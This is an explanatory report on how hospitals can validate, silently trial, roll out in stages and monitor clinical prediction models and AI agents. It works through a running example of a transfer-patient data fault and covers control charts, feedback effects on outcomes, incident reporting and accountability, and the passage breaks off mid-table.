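Many hospitals skip local validation for at least some of their models. In 2023, 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias, according to Healthcare Dive. By 2024, 71% of hospitals with such models had tested all or most of them for accuracy and 57% for bias. Hospitals reported these results themselves in surveys, and a "test" could be anything from a careful study to a quick look at some figures.

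Regulatory clearance does not make up for missing checks. HealthDay (2026) reports that only three of the 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness. Joyce and colleagues point out that many hospital tools are also outside the agency's authority.

### Deliberately incomplete records

A hospital can test for the missing-data fault by taking the complete records of 500 past patients, deleting the blood results from a copy, and running the model on both versions. For the 66-year-old man with the infected gallbladder, deleting three results would lower his score from 18% to 4%, below the alert threshold of 10%. If the same happens to many patients who later deteriorated, the software is treating missing information as a sign of low risk.

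The test also suggests a safer design, in which the software calculates two scores when results are missing, one with normal values and one with plausibly abnormal ones. For this man the alert threshold lies between the two scores, so the software should display "not enough information" and prompt staff to look for the results. If it did this for every patient without a lactate result, staff would soon ignore the message, so the hospital might limit it to transfers.

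Another option is a model that needs less information. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* describes one that uses only four routine vital signs. In a non-randomised trial, care guided by the model was associated with fewer cardiac arrests and deaths. But such a model does not use a high lactate result even when the laboratory has measured it.

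Language models may also fail to react to missing information. In *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026) describe a test with 1,000 simulated consultations about headaches. Models recognised that they could not yet decide in 5.2% of cases when given a complete history, and in only 13.8% when given 20% of one. They also did not consider a wider range of diagnoses with less information. Sivanathan and several of the others work for a company, Atman Labs. Their concern is software that assesses patients without a clinician, so the figures may not apply to a ward. A hospital could run a similar test by withholding the medication list and checking whether the assistant mentions that the list is missing.

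Testing an assistant on records with results deleted covers only the gaps that someone thought to create. Deleting results from ordinary patients' records also doesn't make them equivalent to the records of transferred patients, who may have had treatment that the record doesn't show.

### The silent trial

In a silent trial, the system runs on live data but the staff treating the patients do not see its output. This can reveal faults that no one thought to look for.

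*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which have an obstruction that needs surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on images left out of training. On new patients between August and December 2020, it fell to 0.50, and the model classed every kidney as obstructed. The researchers first suspected that the drop came from differences in the new patients, who were younger and had more obstructions on the right side. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51.

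The main cause was a difference in file format. The training images were processed JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs before running the model raised the AUROC to about 0.85. A retrained version reached 0.91 in a second silent trial, but at the chosen threshold it still flagged nearly half of the kidneys that had no obstruction.

A silent trial also led to changes in CHARTwatch, an early-warning system for general medicine wards. *From compute to care* reports that the trial began in November 2019 and the team extended it from four months to ten because of the pandemic. During the trial, the hospital switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, so the developers had to rescale the results. They also found faulty database connections, and they removed medications and nurses' notes from the inputs without reducing performance.

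Researchers at Stanford ran 12 models silently in early 2023 using software described in *DEPLOYR* (2023). The AUROCs were generally several percentage points lower than on past data, possibly because some inputs in the research database were not available live. *DEPLOYR* recommends that hospitals base the final decision to go live on the silent trial's results.

These published accounts are good evidence that silent trials lead to repairs, but none describes a hospital that abandoned a system after one. Teams may seldom write papers about products they decided not to use, so the accounts may understate how often silent trials stop an installation.

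#### How long it should last

A silent trial has to include enough of the patients the hospital is most worried about. The invented hospital has 160 deteriorating transfers a year, so a three-month trial would include about 40. Suppose the hospital decides in advance not to go live if the model flags fewer than 20 of them. This rule would block the model about 2% of the time if its true sensitivity were 65%, as the developer reported for complete records, and about 96% of the time if it were 35%.

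Hospitals can also use the trial to set the workload. Before launching Sepsis Watch, a system developed at Duke University, staff agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* describes how clinical leaders then reviewed 50 high-risk cases after a 72-hour delay to check the threshold.

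A silent trial creates an ethical problem if the system flags a dangerously ill patient whose doctors have noticed nothing. The Sepsis Watch team told the clinical leaders who could see the output to contact the ward if a patient needed immediate action. Stepping in may change the outcome that the trial measures, but protecting the patient matters more.

#### What it leaves out

Silent trials have no formal guidelines. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found that researchers' methods vary hugely and that some trials used measures of no clinical value. A hospital told that a product "passed a silent trial" should ask what the trial measured. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends recording missing data, delays, results by patient group and how often patients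 fall outside the group the system was built for.

Agents that place orders are harder to test silently than those that only read notes. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports a three-month silent trial of a system that searches notes for side effects of cancer treatment. The system matched human reviewers on severity in 62% of 884 notes. The trial was a fair test because the system only reads. If an agent also places orders, the hospital can log a drug order it would have placed, but the patient never gets the drug, so the next day's blood results don't reflect it. A silent trial therefore tests the agent's first action better than the ones that would follow.

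### Watching clinicians use it

Running the system silently does not reveal how staff will respond to it, because no one acts on its output. To find out, the hospital can ask nurses and doctors to work through past cases on a test copy of the record, with some outputs deliberately wrong, and watch what they do. The nurses at the invented hospital would get the man's chart and its three reassuring screens. If most of them left the interval unchanged because the screens agreed, the hospital would need to show staff that all three depend on one score.

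The observers can also ask each person what the score is for. Abdelqader and colleagues argue that a tool isn't ready if no one can explain what staff should do differently when its output appears. An answer like "a nurse reassesses the patient within 30 minutes" is specific enough for a hospital to test, while "predicts deterioration" is too vague.

Observing people as they use the assistant is a good way to find confusing wording, badly timed alerts and checks that take too long. It is less useful for predicting how they will behave six months later, because people are more careful when someone is watching and may trust the assistant more after weeks of correct outputs.

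### Staged introduction and stopping rules

The hospital can then switch the system on for one or two wards. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* proposes a rollout bed by bed or unit by unit, with a planned response to each alert and rules for stopping. Few hospitals could train every ward at once, so they can draw lots for the order in which wards get the system and compare those that have it with those still waiting. That comparison gives much better evidence about patients' outcomes than a before-and-after comparison.

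It is best to write the stopping rules before the launch, when nobody has a success to defend. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends suspending a system when required inputs are unavailable or its performance falls outside set limits. The invented hospital might adopt these two rules:

- If a transferred patient's blood results are missing, the software shows no score and nurses set the observation interval with NEWS2.
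- If two patients with low scores on the same ward need emergency intensive care within a month, the whole ward goes back to NEWS2 until a doctor has reviewed both cases.

Both rules specify what staff will use instead of the tool. Joyce and colleagues want every hospital to have such a substitute ready, because switching off a tool that staff rely on can disrupt care. Someone on duty at night also needs the authority to apply the rules.

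#### Staged oversight of an agent that prescribes

A hospital can also give an agent more autonomy in stages. In a hypothetical example, an agent prescribes acne creams to outpatients. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the agent's decisions afterwards, and after that they check a weekly sample.

By the 3/*n* rule, if physicians find no serious error in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without one, it could be as high as 0.6%, or about one patient in 170. That rate may be acceptable for acne creams but would not be for blood thinners on a hospital ward. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, a hospital would need to review about 3,000 orders without finding a serious error.

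Requiring approval can stop a bad prescription before the patient starts the drug, while a later review may find it afterward. Checking only a sample of prescriptions will miss most isolated errors. If physicians check 20 of 200 prescriptions a week, they have a 10% chance of seeing any particular one. A sample can still reveal a fault that affects many patients.

A patient count is also weak evidence about an agent that has changed since the count began. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends starting with human approval, limited privileges and a tested fallback, and considering new tests whenever someone changes the model, its instructions or its permissions. Under that approach, the agent might have to return to the first stage if it gets a major update after the 400th patient.

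### The hazard log and the safety case

The checks produce a lot of separate findings, and someone has to make sure that each one leads to action. A *hazard log* is a list of the ways in which a system could harm patients, with the cause of each, the measures against it and the person responsible. An entry for the transfer fault could look like this:

| | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Hazard** | A transferred patient gets a falsely low risk score |
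| **Cause** | The software enters normal values for blood tests done at another hospital |
| **Possible harm** | Late treatment, organ failure, death |
| **Severity and likelihood** | Major; about 48 extra missed alerts a year |
| **Controls** | No score until staff enter or repeat the tests; NEWS2 sets the observation interval |
| **Evidence** | In 500 records with deleted results, the software showed no score; the silent trial included 40 deteriorating transfers |
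| **Remaining risk** | Typing errors; transfers whom staff register as ordinary admissions |
| **Owner** | The hospital's clinical safety officer |
| **Decision** | Do not go live until the vendor has removed the default values |

Reminding staff to be careful with transfers would be a much weaker control, because it relies on a busy nurse remembering a fault that the screen doesn't show.

A *safety case* is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. The invented hospital might claim that its score is safe for setting observation intervals for adults whose blood results are in its own record. It would support this with the local validation, the deletion test and the silent trial, and explain how the software withholds scores from everyone else. The stated use matters because the same evidence would not justify using the score to decide who gets an intensive care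 bed. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an English team that ran its software silently first and used the results to prepare the safety case.

The people who write these two documents often want the system approved, so they may describe the risks they have already controlled and overlook the rest. A hazard that nobody imagined will not be in the log. Joyce and colleagues recommend that a separate team review the installation team's work, with no members in common if possible. It would help if the reviewers included a nurse from the wards that will use the system.

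### Which standards are binding

England requires this kind of work by law. Most of the other well-known documents are voluntary.

| | Applies to | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| **DCB0129** | Manufacturers of health IT used in England | Yes |
| **DCB0160** | Organisations in England that adopt it | Yes |
| **Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance (2025)** | US hospitals and health systems | No |
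| **TRIPOD+AI** | Papers on developing and validating prediction models | No, but journals can require it |
| **DECIDE-AI** | Papers on early clinical evaluation of AI | No, but journals can require it |
| **SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI** | Protocols and reports of randomised trials of AI | No, but journals can require them |

Both the developer and the adopter must carry out a risk assessment, according to NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*. The DCB0129 standard also requires the manufacturer to keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. A company that has already followed ISO 14971, the international risk standard for medical devices, must still comply with DCB0129, according to the NHS's AI and Digital Regulations Service.

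The two standards are under review. NHS England held a public consultation on them from 29 June to 11 September 2026, partly because healthcare technology is changing so fast. Its guidance still treated them as mandatory during the consultation. Compliance has been patchy. In January 2025, the news aggregator Mediformatica carried a report that clinical safety officers had warned of a risk to patients because healthcare organisations had failed to follow the standards.

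The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, issued the guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. Hospitals do not have to follow it to be accredited. Joyce and colleagues note that the guidance counts unsafe recommendations, declining performance and near misses as safety events, even when no one is injured. They also found that no procedures for protecting patients from faulty clinical AI are widely used.

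Reporting standards tell researchers what to disclose, so a paper can follow TRIPOD+AI perfectly and still describe a bad model. They help hospitals by making a model's weaknesses easier to find. Without an obligation to disclose, developers can leave out much of this information. Stanford HAI's *Flying in the Dark* (2021) compared the documentation of 12 Epic models with 220 recommendations from 15 guidelines and found that it met barely 40% of them. Only a third of the models had been tested outside the setting in which they were trained. Epic's documentation may have improved in the five years since.

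### Small hospitals and the cost of waiting

Large centres have the resources for thorough checks. Halamka and Cerrato report that Mayo Clinic reviewed more than 100 clinical AI applications in a year. Many other hospitals have no data scientists. In 2024, 76% of US hospitals in larger systems had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* adds that hospitals that test less include those serving some of the most vulnerable patients.

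Even a well-funded silent trial could not measure the fault at a hospital a tenth the size of the invented one. Such a hospital would have about four deteriorating transfers in three months, too few to distinguish a sensitivity of 35% from one of 65%.

One proposal is a network of shared *assurance laboratories* that would test products for many hospitals. A laboratory could run the tests by patient group and with incomplete records once, on far more patients than a small hospital has. It could not check how each hospital connects the software to its own record, where the transfer fault arose. Each hospital would still have to trace the inputs and run the system silently for a few weeks to see which fields stay empty. Neither task requires waiting for patients to deteriorate, so a small hospital can do both.

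Assurance laboratories would have conflicts of interest. A laboratory that depends on vendors' fees has a reason to be lenient, and a large health system that runs one may also sell its own models or hold shares in a vendor. Hospitals or governments could pay the fees instead, and someone other than the vendor could choose the laboratory. Publishing every result, including failures, would make favouritism easier to detect.

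The other objection is that patients die while a hospital tests a system that could have saved them. The best evidence for this comes from a trial that randomly assigned groups of patients to care with or without an early-warning system called CONCERN. The system reduced mortality by 35.6%, according to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*. If 200 patients a year die at the invented hospital, an equally effective system would prevent about 71 of those deaths, so about 18 preventable deaths would occur during a three-month silent trial.

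That is a serious loss, but the calculation holds only if the system works as well in this hospital as it did in the trial, which the checks are meant to test. Few products have such strong evidence. For one that does, a hospital should keep the silent trial short and move quickly to a staged introduction. For the rest, the benefit lost by waiting is uncertain and probably smaller. Delay is not a good reason to skip the input list and the deletion test in either case, because they take days and would have been enough to find the transfer fault.

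## How would a hospital notice a failure once the system is running?

Suppose the invented hospital fixed its transfer fault before going live. The vendor removed the default values, and staff now type each transferred patient's outside blood results into the record. A year later, a software update renames that field and restores the old defaults, so the model stops receiving the results and fills in normal ones again. Nobody repeats the earlier checks because a renamed field doesn't seem like a new system.

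Many hospitals would not be looking for such a change. Abdelqader and colleagues write that most clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated once they are in use. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies, none of which reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. Yesil's claim that oversight "vanishes" at launch goes further than this finding, because the account is short and second-hand, and a study may leave out monitoring that the hospital does carry out.

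### What a hospital can watch

| Signal | How soon it changes | What the renamed field would do to it |
|---|---|---|
| **Missing inputs** | The same day | Transfers' blood results stop reaching the model |
| **Score distribution** | Days | Transfers' scores bunch at the low end |
| **Alert counts** | Days to weeks | Alerts for transfers fall, with almost no change overall |
| **Overrides** | Days to weeks | Some nurses check transfers more often than the software asks |
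| **Sampled expert review** | Weeks | A reviewer finds outside results that the model did not use |
| **Outcomes by group** | Weeks to months | More transfers deteriorate without an alert |

A hospital can notice a change in the number of missing inputs first, because it can count them without waiting for patients to fall ill. It has to count the inputs that reach the model, because the typed results are still in the record even when the model doesn't receive them. It also has to count the blanks before the software fills them in. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues began their study of two German hospitals with similar checks of the number of patients each year, how common each condition was, and which inputs were available in the source data.

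Counting alerts is a good way to detect a surge, such as the one from Epic's sepsis model early in the pandemic, but it can easily miss a loss of alerts in a small group of patients. In the invented hospital, such a loss would lower the share of all patients flagged from about 14.7% to 14.4% if false alerts stayed the same, and the weekly figure varies by more than that through chance alone.

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, includes override rates among the things to track. But override rates don't capture missed alerts, because staff have nothing to override when no alert appears. To find those, the hospital could instead count how often nurses check a patient sooner than the score requires. A falling override rate is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the alerts have improved or that staff have stopped questioning them.

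Expert review takes more work but gives better answers. At Lausanne University Hospital, a specialist reviews the case when a doctor orders a standard set of sepsis tests. By August 2024, specialists had classified 1,043 suspected cases, confirming sepsis in 45.2%, judging it possible in 32.7% and ruling it out in 22.0% (Despraz, Matusiak and colleagues, 2026, *An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection*). The hospital uses these judgements to train software called HERACLES, which classifies other hospital stays retrospectively and supplies figures for quality-of-care dashboards.

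A review that starts with a doctor's suspicion will miss patients whom nobody suspected, and software does not reliably find them. On a ward where specialists had labelled every stay, HERACLES found only 27% of the confirmed sepsis cases, although that figure is based on just 11 sepsis events. A hospital should add some randomly chosen patients to its reviews. Random sampling also works for language-model summaries. If a fault affects one summary in ten, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one faulty summary, although the reviewer still has to recognise the fault.

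### Control charts

All these figures vary from week to week, so staff need to know how much variation is normal. A *control chart* plots a figure over time between two limits that chance alone would seldom cross. For a proportion, the usual limits are:

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here *p* is the usual proportion and *n* is the number of patients in the week. The invented hospital receives about 38 transfers a week. Suppose 20% of them normally have no blood results available to the model when it first scores them, because staff are still typing the results in. The limits are then about 1% and 39%. The update raises the figure to 60%, so the chart would almost certainly show the problem in the first full week.

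A chart of all 385 weekly admissions would be much less useful. If 10% of the other patients also lack results at the first score, the usual share without results across all admissions is 11.0%, with an upper limit of 15.8%. The update raises that share to only 15.0%, which is below the limit.

The 3 in the formula is a compromise. With limits that wide, chance alone would put a point outside them about once in 370 weeks. Replacing the 3 with 1.96 would reveal small changes sooner but cause a false alarm every 20 weeks on average. A hospital with 40 charts would then get about two false alarms a week instead of one every nine weeks.

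The limits also depend on the period used to set them. If the transfer fault had been there since installation, 60% would be the usual figure, and the chart would show a steady process. The baseline should come from a period when someone had checked that the system was working.

Hospitals have little guidance on choosing limits for AI. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a review of 39 sources, found one guideline, which contained limited advice on measures and statistical methods. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of reviews, still lists which measures should trigger action as a question for future research.

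### How long a fall in sensitivity takes to show

Suppose the hospital has no chart of missing inputs and relies on counting the patients whom the model misses. It expects a sensitivity of p₀ and wants to detect a fall to p₁. The number of deteriorating patients it needs is approximately:

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For transfers, whose sensitivity drops from 65% to 35%:

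n = (1.96 × 0.477 + 0.84 × 0.477)² / 0.30² ≈ 20

For all patients together, sensitivity drops from 65% to 60.2%:

n = (1.96 × 0.477 + 0.84 × 0.489)² / 0.048² ≈ 790

| | Transfers only | All patients |
|---|---|---|
| **Deteriorating patients needed** | 20 | 790 |
| **Deteriorating patients per year** | 160 | 1,000 |
| **Time needed** | Six to seven weeks | More than nine months |
| **Extra missed alerts by then** | 6 | 38 |

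Both columns show the same fault. Mixing transfers with all other patients shrinks the drop from 30 points to 4.8, a factor of 6.25, and the number of patients needed to detect it grows by the square of that factor.

The formula uses the normal approximation, which is rough for 20 patients but good enough here. If the hospital investigates when the model flags eight or fewer of the 20, an exact calculation gives a 76% chance of detecting the fault. The formula also assumes that the hospital knows the expected 65% precisely, one patient's result does not affect another's, staff record every deterioration promptly, and the hospital runs the test once, at the end. Testing every week would raise the chance of a false alarm well above 5%. At a hospital a tenth the size, collecting 20 deteriorating transfers would take 15 months.

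A hospital that wants to look after every patient can use a *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) chart, which people often use to monitor surgeons. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives the standard formula. Each case adds a score to a running total that can't fall below zero:

- **Model missed the patient:** ln(0.65 / 0.35) ≈ +0.62
- **Model flagged the patient:** ln(0.35 / 0.65) ≈ −0.62

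The 0.35 is the share of deteriorating transfers that a working model is expected to miss, and the 0.65 is the share it misses with the fault. Because the two scores are equal in size, staff can add one for a miss and subtract one for a catch. If they investigate when the total reaches six, they will find the fault after 16 deteriorating transfers on average, or about five weeks. A working model would cause a false alarm about every 20 months. If staff investigated at five instead, they would find the fault about a week sooner but have twice as many false alarms.

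### Choosing the groups

These methods can detect failures affecting transferred patients only if the hospital counts those patients separately. The hazard log is a good place to find groups to count separately, and a good way to define them is by which data is missing from their records.

*Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) simulated an update that added laboratory results to a model for emergency patients. The model scored 78,475 past visits three hours after arrival, when some patients had no results yet, and put the riskiest 20% on an alert list. The list included only 4.2% of the patients without results whom the hospital later admitted. When the researchers retrained the old model without laboratory results, its list included 18.8%. At a second hospital, the figures were 4.9% and 22.6%.

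The update added no information about the untested patients. They lost their places on the list because its length was fixed and the tested patients who were ill now scored higher. Overall, the updated model identified more patients who needed admission, so a hospital that looked only at the total would have seen an improvement. The loss appeared in every race, age, sex and insurance group that the researchers checked, so those breakdowns would not have shown that missing tests were the cause.

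Using separate alert thresholds for patients with and without results restored most or all of the lost alerts, with almost no drop in the overall catch rate. No staff acted on these simulated lists, so the study measured places on a list rather than harm. After any update that adds a new kind of data, a hospital should still track alerts separately for patients who lack it.

### Outcomes that the system has changed

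Once staff act on a model's alerts, a patient's outcome is no longer a fair test of the prediction, although the calculations so far treat it as one. In an example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model correctly warns that a patient with sepsis is about to have a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the blood pressure holds. A later evaluation can then count this useful warning as a false alarm.

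The effect can be large. In the invented hospital, the model flags 602 of the 1,000 patients who would deteriorate without help, and 2,280 who would not.

| | Staff prevent none of the flagged cases | Staff prevent half of them |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged patients who deteriorate** | 602 | 301 |
| **Unflagged patients who deteriorate** | 398 | 398 |
| **Measured sensitivity** | 60% | 43% |
| **Measured PPV** | 21% | 10% |

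The model is equally accurate in both columns, but it looks worse in the one where 301 patients were spared the outcome it predicted. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) found errors of similar size in simulations. When a model raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, its measured sensitivity was off by about 40% of the true value and its PPV by about 65%. A hospital that trusted such figures might retrain or abandon a system that was working.

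This also makes the comparison with 65% unreliable. If staff prevent half of the flagged cases, a model that works properly for transfers will have a measured sensitivity of 48%, and the hospital will look for a fault that doesn't exist. A better check is to compare transfers with other patients over the same weeks. If the fault is present, measured sensitivity would be 21% for transfers and 48% for other patients. This comparison assumes that staff respond equally well to alerts in both groups.

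#### Proposed remedies

A hospital could hide the score for a few randomly chosen patients and test the model on them. Ansari and colleagues object that this may put those patients at risk once staff rely on the score. The test would also be slow. Hiding 5% of scores in the invented hospital would leave eight deteriorating transfers a year to study, so collecting 20 would take two and a half years.

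Monitoring only untreated patients avoids the ethical problem but gives a distorted sample. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) explains that untreated patients are mostly those with low predicted risk, and that ignoring this can cause false alarms. It proposes a CUSUM chart whose limits change over time. Its simulations examine how too much trust in a model can delay detection of a decline in the model's performance.

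Adding treatment to the model as another input may not help either. Doctors treat sicker patients more, so the model can learn to associate treatment with higher risk and raise its risk estimate just as the treatment lowers the patient's actual risk.

Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many bad outcomes the alerts prevented and add them back. In a simplified version:

share of patients spared = effect of treatment × increase in the share treated

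Suppose a visit from the rapid response team lowers a patient's risk of deteriorating by 20 percentage points, and the alerts increase the share of patients visited from 5% to 12.5%. The extra visits then prevent deterioration in 0.20 × 0.075 = 1.5% of patients, or 300 a year. Adding these to the 301 flagged patients who deteriorated gives the correct sensitivity of 601/999, or 60%. If the hospital instead estimated that a visit lowers risk by only 10 points, it would add back 150 patients and calculate a sensitivity of 53%.

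In simulations, the full method closely recovered the true figures. On a real ward, it needs an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect, and no one can prove that the estimate accounts for every difference between treated and untreated patients. The method also assumes that the model makes one prediction per patient and influences care only through alerts. Neither assumption holds in the invented hospital, where the score changes every hour and a low score leads nurses to check a patient less often.

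*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) describes another view, in which monitoring should limit how many patients are exposed to a faulty model as well as estimate its performance. This is a strong reason to track missing inputs in the case of the renamed field, because they reveal the fault within a week and treatment cannot change whether a result reached the model.

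#### When a wrong prediction comes true

Withholding care has the opposite effect. In the earlier example, patients were denied ventilators, and their deaths made the model's prediction look correct.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that such harm can occur while the AUROC stays steady. A falling AUROC is just as hard to interpret. It can mean that patients with low scores have lost care they needed. But if the hospital used to treat nobody and now treats patients with high scores, the AUROC falls when the treatment works, because fewer of those patients have the bad outcome.

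They also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after launch, it has not changed outcomes, so it was no use for treatment decisions. Both results come from a simplified setting with two kinds of patient and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. But even outside that setting, a hospital probably needs to know who gained or lost care because of the score. The invented hospital could chart how often nurses observe patients at each level of risk, which would show that transferred patients were getting less attention before any of them became seriously ill.

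### Retraining on affected records

A common response to declining performance is to retrain the model on recent patients, but this can stop alerts that were preventing harm. Suppose 200 patients a year have a high lactate, and 60 of them (30%) would deteriorate without early treatment. The model flags all 200, staff treat them early, and only 15 (7.5%) deteriorate. A model retrained on these records will estimate the risk for patients with a high lactate at 7.5%. That is below the alert threshold of 10%, so the alerts stop. If staff had been relying on them, the number of patients who deteriorate will return to 60 a year.

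*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023) simulated this with data from 130,000 intensive care admissions at two US health systems. The researchers varied how often doctors followed the models and how well the treatment worked, and kept sensitivity at 90%.

| Simulated situation | Result |
|---|---|
| **Hospital retrains a model that predicts death** | Specificity falls by 9–39% after one retraining |
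| **Hospital builds that model after using one for kidney injury** | Specificity falls by 8–15% |
| **Hospital uses both models at once** | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1–28% |

The last two rows matter because hospitals seldom have just one model. Preventing kidney damage also prevents some deaths, so a model that predicts death is trained on records that the kidney model has already changed. The ranges are wide because they depend on assumptions, such as how often doctors will follow a model, which a hospital rarely knows in advance. These results come from simulations, so they show what damage is possible but don't measure what has occurred.

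Scotland's SPARRA score predicts emergency hospital admissions, and general practitioners can already see the scores from version 3. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that these doctors may act on the scores, which could change the outcomes that version 4 learns from.

The way hospitals record a condition can also change. In Lausanne, the share of stays with a sepsis code rose from 1.55% to 3.58% in wards that used the new sepsis programme, but did not change significantly in the comparison wards. The share that HERACLES flagged rose much less, from 4.28% to 5.16%, so most of the increase in codes probably came from better documentation. A model retrained on the codes would estimate that sepsis was more than twice as common as before.

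In the simulation, no method of updating a model worked in every case. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Akhil Vaid, who led the study, recommends that health systems track which patients a model's predictions have affected. This is sensible, but the record would not show what would have happened to those patients without the predictions. Dropping them from the training data would leave mainly low-risk patients.

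Balcarcel and colleagues favour the causal methods described earlier, which estimate a patient's risk under a specified treatment. They also suggest randomly assigning whole units or hospitals to use a model or not. Such a trial gives the clearest evidence about patients' outcomes, but it can take years, and the model may be out of date by the time it ends. In the meantime, a hospital can measure how often clinicians follow the model. If the model's accuracy seems to fall, successful treatment is a more likely explanation when clinicians nearly always follow it than when they ignore it.

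### Incident reports

Patients and their families are often the first to notice a problem. Joyce and colleagues point out that patients and families can seldom see that software was involved, so their complaints do not mention it. Staff may not know either. The night nurse in the earlier example saw an observation interval of six hours, but the screen did not show that a prediction model had set it. She would report that staff recognised a patient's sepsis late, without mentioning the model. Frequent updates make this worse, because they can add an AI feature to a familiar screen without anyone explaining it to users.

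Duke Health in North Carolina has added an AI flag to its ordinary incident report form. When someone ticks it, a clinician with AI expertise, a member of the AI governance team and the people responsible for the tool join the usual investigation. They record the cause and severity even if nobody was harmed. Dashboards show the number of incidents for each tool and location, adjusted for volume. Complaints about usability, fairness and workflow that do not count as safety events go on a separate list.

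This is a good design because it adds little work for staff, but the flag depends on the reporter knowing or guessing that AI was involved. A hospital could instead have the software list in every incident report the scores, summaries and agent actions that affected the patient in the previous two days. Staff would then need to report only what they saw.

A hospital may see only one puzzling case while 30 others with the same software each see one too. By August 2026, ECRI, a non-profit organisation that works on patient safety, had extended its confidential network for reporting problems to cover errors and near misses involving AI (Pennic, 2026, *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*).

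ECRI also surveyed 124 people who lead quality, safety, risk or compliance work in hospitals. In the past year, 31% had come across an AI output that they thought was wrong or misleading, and 9% said an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Another 35% were unsure either whether an error had occurred or whether one had reached a patient; Pennic's article is inconsistent about which. The survey is small, and it counts people rather than AI outputs, so it gives no error rate for any tool. The number of unsure answers is still worrying because the respondents are responsible for knowing about such errors.

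Voluntary reports have the same limitation. Ten reports about one product could mean that it is dangerous, that it is widely used, or that its users are careful to report problems. The American College of Radiology runs a registry that partly solves this by automatically collecting results from certain AI tools at many hospitals, including cases where nothing went wrong. A similar registry for deterioration models could reveal a fault affecting transferred patients much sooner than one small hospital could.

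### Switching it off and finding the patients

An alarm is useful only if someone can act on it. Joyce and colleagues recommend a searchable inventory of every clinical AI tool in the organisation, with a named person accountable for each tool and a replacement named when that person leaves.

More people should be able to stop a tool than to restart it. In the invented hospital, the nurse in charge of a ward could suspend the score there at any hour, and the clinical safety officer could suspend it everywhere. Only a group that included someone from outside the installation team could turn it back on. Needlessly suspending a system that is preventing deaths can harm patients, so it helps if staff can suspend the score for transfers alone.

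Suspending the score also means removing it from everything that uses it. If the invented hospital hid the number but left the observation intervals, review list and handover summaries unchanged, nurses would still be following the faulty score without seeing it. Nurses would need to calculate NEWS2 for each transferred patient and set a new observation interval. If transferred patients stay five days on average, about 27 are in the hospital at any time, so nurses could examine all of them within a few hours. When the hospital switches off an agent, someone must also review the orders it has already placed, because they will otherwise go ahead.

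Staff then have to find the patients already affected by the fault. If it lasted seven weeks, the hospital would have received about 270 transferred patients. The model would have left about 230 of them unflagged, and about 14 of those would have deteriorated. Reviewers should start with those 14, then check the rest for later harm, such as readmission or kidney failure after discharge. For each patient, they can recalculate the score with the outside blood results to see whether it would have crossed the threshold.

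To investigate a failure, a hospital needs a log of the data the model received at the time, including which values the software filled in. The patient's current record can't replace this log, because late entries and corrections may have since filled the gaps. The log should also contain the model's version, its score, where the score appeared and what staff did next. The hospital could also use the log when retraining the model, since it shows whose care the model influenced.

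Some patients will have gone to other hospitals or died, and someone has to contact them or their families. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) proposes that hospitals set procedures, before anything goes wrong, for investigating incidents, telling patients and offering redress. A patient who now needs dialysis may not know that a blank field delayed his treatment, and the log may be the only evidence of it.

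## Who is answerable when a patient is harmed?

The 66-year-old man with the infected gallbladder needs dialysis partly because a model treated his missing blood results as normal. The developer chose that default. The record-system vendor put the model's score on the screen, the hospital used it to decide how often nurses checked him, and a nurse followed that schedule. Each can blame one of the others with some justification.

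### What each party controls and can know

| | Controls | Can know | Main legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | Training data, label, default values, testing | That its test left out incomplete records | Make a reasonably safe product and warn of its dangers |
| **Record-system vendor** | Data fields, updates, what the screen shows | Which fields an update changes | The same, for its own software |
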